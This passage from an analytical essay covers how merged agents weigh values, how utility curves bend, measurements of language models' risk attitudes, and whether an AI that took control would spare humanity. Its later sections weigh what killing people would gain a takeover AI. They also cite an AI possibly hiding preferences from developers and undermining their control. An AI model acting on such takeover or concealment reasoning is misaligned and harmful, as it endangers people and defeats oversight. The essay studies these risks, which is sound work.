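| Observations | Minor value's weight if it predicts better | Minor value's weight if it predicts worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.000001 |
| 15 | 0.970 | 0.00000003 |
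| 20 | 0.999 | 0.000000001 |

Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which almost cancels a starting ratio of 1 to 999. A minor value that started at one in a million would need only ten more doublings. If both utilities are logarithmic, the minor value's share of resources rises along with its weight. If both are linear, with one point per unit, it gets nothing until the tenth observation and everything from then on.

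The major party would agree to this because it is giving up resources in a situation that it hardly expects to arise. Suppose each observation is either a success or a failure, and the minor party gives success a probability of 0.8 while the major party gives it 0.4. Ten successes in a row then have a probability of about 11 percent by the minor party's beliefs and about 0.01 percent by the major party's.

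A real sequence would also contain some failures, each of which divides the minor value's odds by 3. If successes happen 80 percent of the time, the minor value needs about 21 observations to reach even odds. If they happen 40 percent of the time, its odds fall by about a third with each observation. Its forecast of 80 percent doesn't need to be exactly right for its odds to rise. At a true rate of 65 percent, that forecast is still closer than 40 percent by the relevant measure, so the minor value slowly gains, while at 60 percent it slowly loses.

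These gains depend on forecasting ability, not on how much the value matters. A party that predicts cake colors well gains influence over everything else the agent controls. A party that assigns zero probability to an event that then happens loses its weight forever, whether it started at 0.001 or 0.999.

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob took Alice's confidence as evidence that the cake might be red, they would disagree less and have less to bet on. The parties also have to keep to the arrangement after one of them has lost. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build separate ones. A policy that gives each nation more influence if its forecasts prove right makes sharing look better to both beforehand, but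 the nation whose forecasts fail will lose influence.

### Which traders survive in a market

Economists had already found a similar process in markets, where traders with different beliefs bet against each other by buying different assets. In Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), traders with logarithmic utility divide their investments between an asset that pays if event A happens and one that pays if event B happens. Each trader puts a fraction of her investment into the first asset equal to the probability she gives to A. If all the traders are equally patient, whenever A happens, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities for A. This is the same rule as Critch and Russell's, with shares of wealth in place of weights.

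For other concave utilities, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln β − I,

where β is her discount factor and I is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to her beliefs. Relative entropy is the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability of what happens exceeds the logarithm of the trader's probability. It is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is lower than somebody else's almost surely vanishes, which means that her consumption approaches zero.

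Her starting weight in the sum that the market maximizes can't save her, because it adds only a constant to the equation, while the difference between the indexes is multiplied by time. For the same reason, a tiny starting weight can't ruin a trader with the highest index. Blume and Easley (2006) write in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation.

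The index also measures accuracy and patience on the same scale. In the earlier example of a yearly supply, a minor value with a discount factor of 0.99 eventually received nearly everything, while the major value had a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose the agent also tosses a fair coin each year, and the major value's beliefs about the coin are correct. If the minor value puts the chance of heads at 60 percent, its error almost exactly cancels its advantage in patience. At 59 percent it still ends up with nearly everything, and at 61 percent it ends up with almost nothing.

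The result requires utilities whose slope becomes infinite at zero, and a total supply that neither runs out nor grows too fast. It also requires complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley find that when some bets are unavailable, the shape of a trader's utility can affect whether she survives, and the market may not favor traders with accurate beliefs. A merged agent that can make its policy depend on everything it observes is closer to the complete-market case.

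Traders in *The Market Organism* never change their forecasting models. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders who learn. It measures a trader's performance by regret, the amount by which her wealth growth falls short of what the best fixed investment rule would have achieved in hindsight. A trader survives only if her regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some constant. A Bayesian who starts with a finite list of models that includes the true one drives out even a learner whose regret grows only logarithmically. But if the list omits the true model, the Bayesian vanishes in competition with any learner whose average regret goes to zero, however close the nearest model on the list is to the truth. Small random errors in updating can have the same effect.

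So a minor value with slightly better forecasts may not keep its lead if conditions change. To make Bayesian learning more robust, Easley and colleagues modify the update so that no model's weight becomes too small to recover. Merging parties could similarly set a minimum weight for each value. By Critch and Russell's theorem, this would generally be inefficient by the parties' own beliefs, but a minor party might accept the loss to protect itself against its own bad forecasts.

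### Should a merged agent honor bets like these?

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right to expect 27. If the cake is red with probability p, the bet gives Alice 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), for a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. A robot that weights them equally would therefore split the cake, whatever its own estimate of p. Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since the parties agree only because their beliefs conflict.

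Mongin proved in 1995 that when the members' beliefs differ, a merged agent with one set of probabilities and one utility function must in general either override some unanimous preferences or copy a single member. If it copies the major party, it gives the minor value no weight.

Economists have mostly responded by weakening the Pareto condition. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) reviews these attempts. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the merged agent should respect unanimity only about gambles on events to which all members give the same probability. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of their beliefs.

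But people can give an event the same probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Alice has learned that it isn't in the first, and Bob has learned that it isn't in the second. Each gives the third box a probability of one half, although together they know enough to be certain the prize is there. If both prefer a safe payment to a bet on the third box, the condition requires the merged agent to take the payment. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help, because it still gives the third box a probability of one half.

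Pivato and Tchouante deal with values and beliefs separately. For values, they use events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their beliefs are otherwise very different. People may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if we could measure it precisely enough, almost everyone would give its tenth decimal digit a 1 in 10 chance of being 7. If the merged agent never reverses unanimous preferences about gambles on such events, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights that are zero or positive. This condition doesn't restrict the agent's beliefs. A second condition covers gambles with only two possible results, where all members agree on which result is better. If everyone maximizes expected utility, this second condition makes the agent's beliefs a weighted average of the members' beliefs but doesn't restrict its values.

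Under this approach, good forecasts may give the minor party more influence over the merged agent's beliefs, but its weight in the utility function stays at 0.001. The agent splits the cake, and neither party gets a windfall after ten successful predictions. This seems reasonable for a government. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion under which restricting trade can be better when people's beliefs differ. But parties deciding whether to merge will judge the offer by their own beliefs, and both would choose a robot that bets over one that splits the cake.

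Beliefs can also be hard to tell from stakes. In a 2022 draft of the same paper, Pivato and Tchouante point out that a person's utility may depend on which situation arises, in which case her choices among gambles don't reveal her probabilities. Tom might accept a bet on a large universe because he thinks one is likely or because his money would do more good there. Partly for this reason, Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject aggregating beliefs and values separately. Sprumont instead keeps the full Pareto condition and accepts that the group will no longer maximize expected utility.

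### Values that share one mind

Values inside one mind usually rely on the same beliefs. A woman uses the same predictions whether she is acting for strangers or for herself, so nothing she observes can show that one concern had better predictions behind it than the other. If her weights are degrees of belief in moral theories, a new argument about ethics might change them, but a new measurement of the universe shouldn't, unless the theories had predicted different results. An agent formed by an earlier merger could be an exception if it still keeps a separate record of what each party expected.

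Differing stakes can still help a minor value in a single mind. Critch and Russell's weighted sum multiplies each party's probability for what the agent observes by that party's utility, so doubling either one has the same effect on the agent's choice. If beliefs are shared and both values are linear, starting at one point per unit, a minor value with a weight of 0.001 gets nothing at first. If ten discoveries in a row then each double its points per unit without changing the major value's, the agent switches the whole stock to the minor value after the tenth.

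## Are utilities linear, concave or satiable in resources?

Each of those ten discoveries doubled what a unit of resources could do for the minor value, without changing how much the results were worth under that value. The shape of a utility curve likewise depends on both how much output the resources produce and how much additional output is worth.

### Two reasons for a curve to bend

Suppose a value is about paperclips, x units of resources make q(x) paperclips, and q paperclips are worth v(q) points. The utility of the resources is then V(x) = v(q(x)), and its slope is

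V′(x) = v′(q)·q′(x).

The curve flattens if further paperclips matter less, if they take more resources to make, or both.

| Paperclips from x units | Points from q paperclips | Utility of x units |
|---|---|---|
| x | √q | √x |
| √x | q | √x |
| √x | q² | x |

A merged agent would treat the values in the first two rows identically until technology changes. If a new machine can turn each unit of resources into one paperclip, the first curve stays √x, but the second becomes a straight line.

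On one planet, extraction costs often rise because people mine the richest ore first. This matters less for galaxies, since a second galaxy can hold about as much of any resource as the first. If an agent's utility is still concave in resources at that scale, it is probably because the agent values each additional unit of output less than the last.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the same distinction. It proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If an AI values paperclips linearly, knows that resources convert linearly into paperclips, and chooses whatever serves its values better, it must be risk-neutral in resources. Training that makes it risk-averse must therefore change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the values would change, because an irrational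 or badly informed AI would do poorly in the rest of its training.

### How people gamble and give

Most people are risk-averse about money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with real payoffs in which Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more risk-averse, relative to the size of the gamble, as the stakes rose. With a logarithmic or power utility curve and no other wealth, a person would give up the same percentage of a gamble's expected value for certainty at any stakes. But the experiments don't rule out a logarithmic curve, because people do have other wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in the bank is almost risk-neutral about $10 and much less so about $20,000.

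It is also somewhat unclear what such choices measure. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the large sum. Expected-utility theory represents both with a concave utility function. If people dislike risk for its own sake, their choices between gambles make them look easier to satisfy than they are.

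People tend to give a fixed fraction of their resources to charity, whatever the price of doing good. Logarithmic utilities would explain this, but Forethought also suggests another explanation, in which a person contains two subagents that bargain over what she does, one caring only about her own goods and the other only about shared goods.

Suppose the subagents have linear utilities and maximize Nash's weighted product. If the charitable subagent has a bargaining power of 0.05, the donation is 5 percent of the budget regardless of the price, because the price only rescales that subagent's utility.

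A gamble could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a woman with $100,000 can exchange it for an even chance of $40,000 or $170,000. Two linear subagents that keep to their 95–5 split would both accept, because the average is $105,000. With logarithmic utilities, the gamble is worth about $82,500 to her, so she would refuse. I expect most people would refuse, which favors concave utilities, at least for their own consumption. Some donors may not be maximizing anything and may give 5 percent out of habit.

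We can test whether utility from helping others flattens more slowly than utility from one's own consumption by looking at how much the very rich give away. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for her own consumption and linear utility for charity. If she earns $100,000 and gives away $2,000, she would still keep only $98,000 if she earned more, so with an income of $100 million she would give away 99.9 percent of it. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that wealth would yield $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent.

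That is far from what the simple model predicts. Perhaps billionaires' concern for others flattens about as fast as their self-interest, or some of their self-interested wants hardly flatten at all. They might also have a linear concern so weak that even a billion dollars isn't enough for them to start spending on it. Forethought takes the figure as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly raise the share people give.

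### Why linear values might dominate

When one utility function is linear and the rest are concave, all resources beyond a certain amount go to the linear one. Forethought expects advanced AI to make the people who allocate society's resources millions or even billions of times richer than people are now, which could take them well past that amount. Most resources would then go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

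Linear preferences needn't be altruistic. Forethought's examples include people who value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, who collect galaxies, who want ever more shrines to themselves, or who want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant sense, about 1 in 100 people with linear preferences will be.

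Reflection might also make linear views more common. Someone who thinks a happy life is equally valuable whatever happens in distant galaxies must value a million such lives a million times as much as one. Forethought finds it plausible that people with superintelligent advisers would move toward such views. But in the same essay, Forethought doubts that reflection leads everyone to the same values, and lists the mathematical form of diminishing returns among the questions people could still disagree about.

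A third argument is that people with concave values may trade away their claims on distant or uncertain resources. Suppose Ada has utility √x and Ben has utility x. Each owns 200 units near Earth and 400 units in a distant galaxy, which has an even chance of being useless because aliens already occupy it. Ada would trade her distant units for anything above about 173 nearby ones, and Ben would offer as many as 200. If they agree on 190, the results are as follows.

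| | Ada's units | Ben's units | Ada's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade, galaxy free | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| After the trade, galaxy free | 390 | 810 | 32.5% |
| Before the trade, galaxy occupied | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| After the trade, galaxy occupied | 390 | 10 | 97.5% |

Ben ends up with most of the resources if there are many, and Ada ends up with nearly all of them if there are few. On average, Ada gives up only 10 units out of 400. Forethought concludes that people with sublinear preferences may end up controlling few resources, which seems right for the futures with the most resources.

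The timing of a bargain also matters. Forethought notes that people with both concave and linear wants might be easy to satisfy if they bargained now, because the concave wants would account for most of what they care about getting. Once they are rich, only the linear wants remain, and a modest amount of resources won't satisfy those.

All of this requires people to have some preference that is linear in resources. Forethought says it is "massively uncertain" about the structure of people's preferences in the long run, and I don't think the evidence on giving should make anyone more confident.

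### Values with a limit

Many ordinary wants are satiable, and a coherent agent can have a limit on everything it values. Forethought recommends aiming for AIs with the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. With α = 0.01, the first $394 brings about 98 percent of the highest possible utility. The agent would rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of the whole universe.

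Forethought admits that this looks unwise but argues that reflection wouldn't undermine it. The agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so nobody can exploit it by offering a cycle of trades. Nobody can persuade it that risks average out over many repetitions either, because if it dislikes each of a set of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set. This is a good answer to the idea that coherence alone pushes agents toward linear values, but it doesn't tell us which values an agent will start with.

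Linear utility also has a coherence problem. Suppose the stock of resources will be 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. With linear utility, each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent that must assign a finite utility to every lottery of this kind needs a bounded utility function.

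An agent whose utility has a limit may still need vast resources to get close to it. If α is one in a trillion, for example, the agent would need trillions of dollars. But where utility levels off at a low level of resources, Forethought thinks a small fraction of cosmic resources could be enough for a future close to the best possible on many views.

### Values that rise faster than resources

Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. This agent would value an even chance of getting all the matter it could ever use twice as much as getting half of that matter for certain.

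The shape of an agent's utility in resources depends on how resources convert into what it values, as well as on the values themselves. If an agent's utility were quadratic in brain size, but a brain twice as large took four times as much matter to build and run, its utility would be linear in matter. If its utility were quadratic in matter, the argument about great wealth would favor it over agents with linear values, because its marginal utility would keep rising.

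Infinite expected utilities are also a bigger problem for an agent whose utility grows faster than linearly in resources. Suppose each doubling of the agent's stock is a third as likely as the one before. Expected utility is then finite if utility is linear but infinite if it is quadratic, because each doubling multiplies quadratic utility by four and divides the probability by only three.

### Does one insatiable want make the whole insatiable?

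An AI whose wants were all satiable might take what it needed and leave the rest. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is unlikely. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but doesn't spend her life stockpiling oxygen. Her wish to improve the world has no such limit, so the sum of the two preferences is insatiable. Likewise, an AI with many goals needs only one insatiable goal to have a use for all the resources it can get.

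Even an agent with a limited goal might use all the resources available to it. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep using energy to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defenses against anyone who might paint it blue.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the sum is insatiable. If one term in a sum always rises with resources and no other term falls, the sum always rises too. A minor value is therefore no longer guaranteed the resources left over when a major value is satiated.

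An agent can still satisfy a satiable want alongside an insatiable one. The diver's wish to improve the world has no limit, but she still buys air. She needs air to do anything else, but she might also buy her mother flowers, which do nothing for the rest of the world. Likewise, a merged agent spends resources on a satiable want whenever this adds more to the weighted sum than spending them on the insatiable want would. Yudkowsky and Soares say that leaving people alone would take few of an AI's resources, but some, so the AI would need a reason to do it. A small satiable concern for people is such a reason, and the dispute is then about whether it outweighs what the AI could otherwise do with those resources.

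They also give an example in which real concern did not prevent harm. Many people care about chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. This shows that people can care about something and still harm it when protecting it would mean giving up too much else they want, which is a separate point from satiability.

An insatiable major value excludes a weak linear one only if its marginal utility stays high enough, so the red car is a weaker case than it seems. Suppose a permanently red car is worth 1 point, and every 100 units spent on guarding it halve the chance that someone repaints it. The AI would always prefer more guards, so its preference never fully satiates. But after 1,300 units the chance of failure is about 1 in 8,000, and the next unit is worth less than a millionth of a point. Suppose the AI also has a minor value that is linear, gaining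 one point per unit, with a weight of one in a million. Given 10,000 units, it would spend about 1,280 on the car and the other 8,720 on the minor value.

### Utilities measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the utilities of 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitted a utility to each outcome. The largest models' choices formed cycles in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible results than smaller models' utilities were.

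To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities, for example the number of lives saved in a particular country. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b depend on the good, and report that it often fitted very well. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. They calculated from such curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

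The logarithmic curve is suggestive, but I would be careful with it because the method infers the gap between two utilities partly from how consistently a model prefers one outcome to the other. If a model preferred 20 lives to 10 as consistently as 2,000 to 1,000, its utility would appear logarithmic, even if that consistency reflected how clearly the numbers differed rather than how much the lives mattered to it.

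Gambles measure curvature more directly. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, to find the sure amount at which each model switched. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and the researchers count the latter as perfect risk neutrality.

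They then used gambles in dollars, with average payoffs ranging from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average, with equal probability. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up 13 percent of the average payoff for certainty, whatever the size of the gamble. The last two columns of the table give the models' results as γ, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls (0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic), again assuming no other wealth.

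| Model | Given up for certainty at $10 | At $10 million | γ at $10 | γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | About 0 | Within 4% of 0 | About 0 | Within 0.3 of 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.9 |

No single power curve or logarithm describes the last three rows, because γ rises with the stakes. Forethought's bounded curve doesn't fit them either. Under that curve, an agent that gave up 5 percent at $10 would already give up almost 50 percent at $1,000.

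Some models' answers also depended on who would benefit. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 when choosing for a person and 9.48 when choosing for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all three cases. When the researchers told models that the tokens would also determine something else, such as extra computing power for the AI or money for the person, most of the reliable changes were toward caution.

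Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk-neutral because they calculate expected values and use them to choose. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made this calculation easier. If they are right, the linear curve reflects how the models answer questions and may not describe what they would do with resources of their own.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, also found that context matters, with the wording of a scenario explaining much of the variation in models' appetite for risk. Like people, models often took more risk when they stood to lose something than when they stood to gain. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits many utility curves to models' choices, including linear, power and bounded ones and some that treat losses differently from gains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language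 models* (2026), curvature was about the same for gains and losses, and models' ratings of how outcomes felt did not robustly help explain their choices.

A model's stated utilities may not guide its effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country, then made these outcomes depend on whether the model succeeded at a task. Its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap".

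Training can change a model's utility curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with Forethought's bounded utility function and α = 0.01. They then trained four open models to answer as they would if given such a description. On tests that changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models made the choice that fits the curve 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original format. For two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The Gemma models' learned risk aversion carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved, so a model can have different curves for different goods.

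### Looking for a cheap want

A 2026 proposal, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, would look for satiable wants directly. Redwood, an AI safety organization, suggests offering an AI a choice between two options on a real task:

- a guaranteed outcome S, such as a sum of money or a high score, perhaps with a bonus for good work
- a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap outcome the AI wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome

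The developers adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent. On a scale where the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the best cheap outcome has a utility of 1, S without the bonus is worth about 0.99. They then give the AI S for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

In an informal trial, Claude 4.6 Opus mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Redwood Research doesn't know how much to trust these answers, since an AI might hide preferences it expects its developers to dislike.

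The proposal also shows how satisfying one want can lead an AI to act on another. Suppose 90 percent of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10 percent is a misaligned ambition. Once the first part is fully satisfied, the AI will use any further resources for the ambition. Redwood notes that this AI would still be more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious one, because it could lose what it already has.

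### From dollars to galaxies

These experiments can show whether a model's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility curve, how that curve bends between $10 and $10 million, and whether the model will pay for some cheap thing it wants. They can't show how the curve continues for resources on the scale of a galaxy. Asking the model about a trillion dollars doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't have a trillion dollars to spend.

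A utility function can look linear over the measured range and still be bounded. Forethought describes an agent with the same bounded utility function but with α equal to one in a million. The agent is almost exactly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it seems risk-neutral with small sums. But it prefers a 51 percent chance of about $3.9 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe.

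It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a linear want because it doesn't affect choices at lower stakes. Suppose an agent has two wants. Spending x dollars on the first is worth ln x points, and each dollar spent on the second is worth a trillionth of a point. With less than $1 trillion, the agent spends everything on the first want, so it chooses among gambles of up to $10 million exactly as it would without the second want. With $100 trillion, it would spend $1 trillion on the first want and $99 trillion on the second.

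## Would a tiny weight on people keep them alive and well?

Nobody has measured any agent's utility at the scale of resources an AI would have if it took control of the world. Suppose such an AI mostly wants something unrelated to people, but also cares about them slightly. In the two-value model, what it mostly wants is the major value, and its concern for people is the minor value. Some researchers think even a tiny concern would keep humanity alive, because sparing people would take so small a part of what the AI controlled. Others expect the AI to kill everyone anyway.

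### What would it cost to spare people?

An AI that gives people no weight at all won't give up any resources for their sake, however few they need. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in plants and animals, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

If the weight is positive, it matters how much the AI would have to give up to keep people alive. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave that much uncollected to keep Earth sunlit. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use only 800 gigawatts, about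 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, though growing their food on farms takes much more light than that.

Leaving a gap in the collectors could be awkward. Collectors nearer the Sun would normally orbit faster than Earth, so the gap wouldn't stay in line with the planet by itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement. The collectors' waste heat could also cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

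Earth's matter is useful too. The planet has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, but about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets.

Keeping people alive could also delay an AI's spread into space. The expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later reaches fewer of them. It could probably grow fastest by using Earth's oceans to cool its computers and turning the planet into space probes. In *Astronomical waste* (2013), Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued from the age of the universe that each year of waiting loses at most about one part in 10 billion of the accessible value. Commenting on Soares's post ten years later, he guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by about a month. He put the total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood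 Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), similarly thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month.

### How large a weight would pay for it?

Let the minor value's utility be 0 if people die and 1 if the AI spares them. Let the major value's utility rise linearly from 0 with no resources to 1 with everything the AI can reach. By the condition for a satiable purchase, the AI spares people if w/(1 − w) exceeds the fraction of its reachable resources it gives up by doing so. For fractions this small, the weight needed is almost equal to the fraction.

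The table gives that weight for an AI that can reach only the Solar System and for one that can reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. The galaxy and star counts are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The first column treats delays as fractions of the Sun's remaining five billion years, and the second uses Christiano's upper bound for them.

| What the AI gives up | Weight needed, Solar System | Weight needed, a billion galaxies |
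|---|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| A month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| A year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

For an AI confined to the Solar System, the largest loss from sparing people is Earth's matter. If it could use only rock and metal from the inner planets, Earth would be half of its resources, and people would need a weight above one third. For an AI that can reach a billion galaxies, almost all of the loss comes from delay. Waiting a month loses it as much as 800 million stars, while leaving Earth its sunlight loses it less than a billionth of one star. The famous question of whether an AI would spare Earth a little sunlight is therefore about one of the smallest losses.

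Whether a concern counts as tiny also depends on the scale. In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, a reader imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose as many points by killing eight billion people as by giving up 8 million stars. If we scale its utilities to the Solar System, people have more than 99.9999 percent of the weight. If we scale them to a billion galaxies, people have a weight of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, although the AI's preferences are the same. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. At Christiano's upper bound, it would wait about seven hours.

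### When the price is much higher

These figures assume a patient AI with no rivals. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay reduces everything the AI could achieve by about 0.25 percent, so people need a weight of about 0.0025. Even at 0.0012 percent a year, the reduction is one part in a million. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a very small motivation might fail. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

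A race between AIs also raises the weight people need to survive. A delay of a few days makes little difference to the total resources the AIs can reach, but it could decide which AI gets them. If sparing people lowers an AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point, people need a weight of about 0.01. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

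People could also threaten the AI. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing everyone seems easier than guarding against this. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could reduce the danger to almost nothing using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with him, adds that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. These replies are convincing for an AI that already has full control. But while an AI is still taking over and might lose, killing people could improve its odds by far more than a trillionth.

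An AI that gives people a tiny weight might also never get around to helping them. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations rarely act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other activities, even when doing so would take few resources. A real AI might have the same problem, although a perfect maximizer would not.

### A share of resources or a rate of exchange?

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. By this definition, an AI that is one trillionth kind spends a trillionth of its resources on them, but an AI with a weight of one trillionth on people might spend nothing.

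A critic of Greenblatt's notes objected that if a peach is worth $5 to him and an apple $0.05, he buys only peaches rather than devoting 1 percent of his pantry to apples. Likewise, he argued, if sparing Earth means giving up a galaxy, an AI with a slight preference for sparing Earth will take the galaxy, even if it has a billion others. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning that a billionth is an enormous amount.

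The two kinds of caring correspond to different curves for the major value. The difference is clearest if we keep the AI's preferences fixed and increase the resources it can reach.

| Major value | If the price is a fixed amount, such as Earth's sunlight | If the price is a fixed fraction, such as a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Growth makes no difference | Growth makes the AI less willing to pay |
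| Logarithmic | Growth makes the AI more willing to pay | Growth makes no difference |

If the AI's major value is logarithmic, losing one part in 100 billion of its stock lowers that value by about 10⁻¹¹ points however large the stock is, so Greenblatt's description fits. If the major value is linear, the loss is 10⁻¹¹ of a star for an AI with one star and a billion stars for an AI with 10²⁰. The critic is right about the linear AI with 10²⁰ stars, unless its concern for people is worth a billion stars.

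Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than this on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. This shows that motivations of that size are common at present levels of wealth. But for an AI with a billion galaxies, a trillionth is 100 million stars, and the comparison holds only if additional resources add so little to the AI's other goals that it would consider that many stars trivial.

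Greenblatt thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. If each star is worth a point to such a person, sparing everyone is worth more than 100 billion points. On the scale of a billion galaxies, that is a weight of only about a billionth, but it would be enough to justify a ten-year delay. So a very small weight can represent what most of us would call a strong moral conviction.

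### Would an AI have any concern for people?

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault applies to an AI that doesn't care about people. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and says that whether he wants to is nearly all that matters. Some readers objected that Arnault has given a great deal to charity. But he has enough money for only about two billion gifts of $77, and there are many more than two billion ways to spend $77, so the small size of a gift isn't enough reason for him to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares write, more exactly, that an AI won't leave people their 800 gigawatts unless it prefers the result to everything else it could do with that power.

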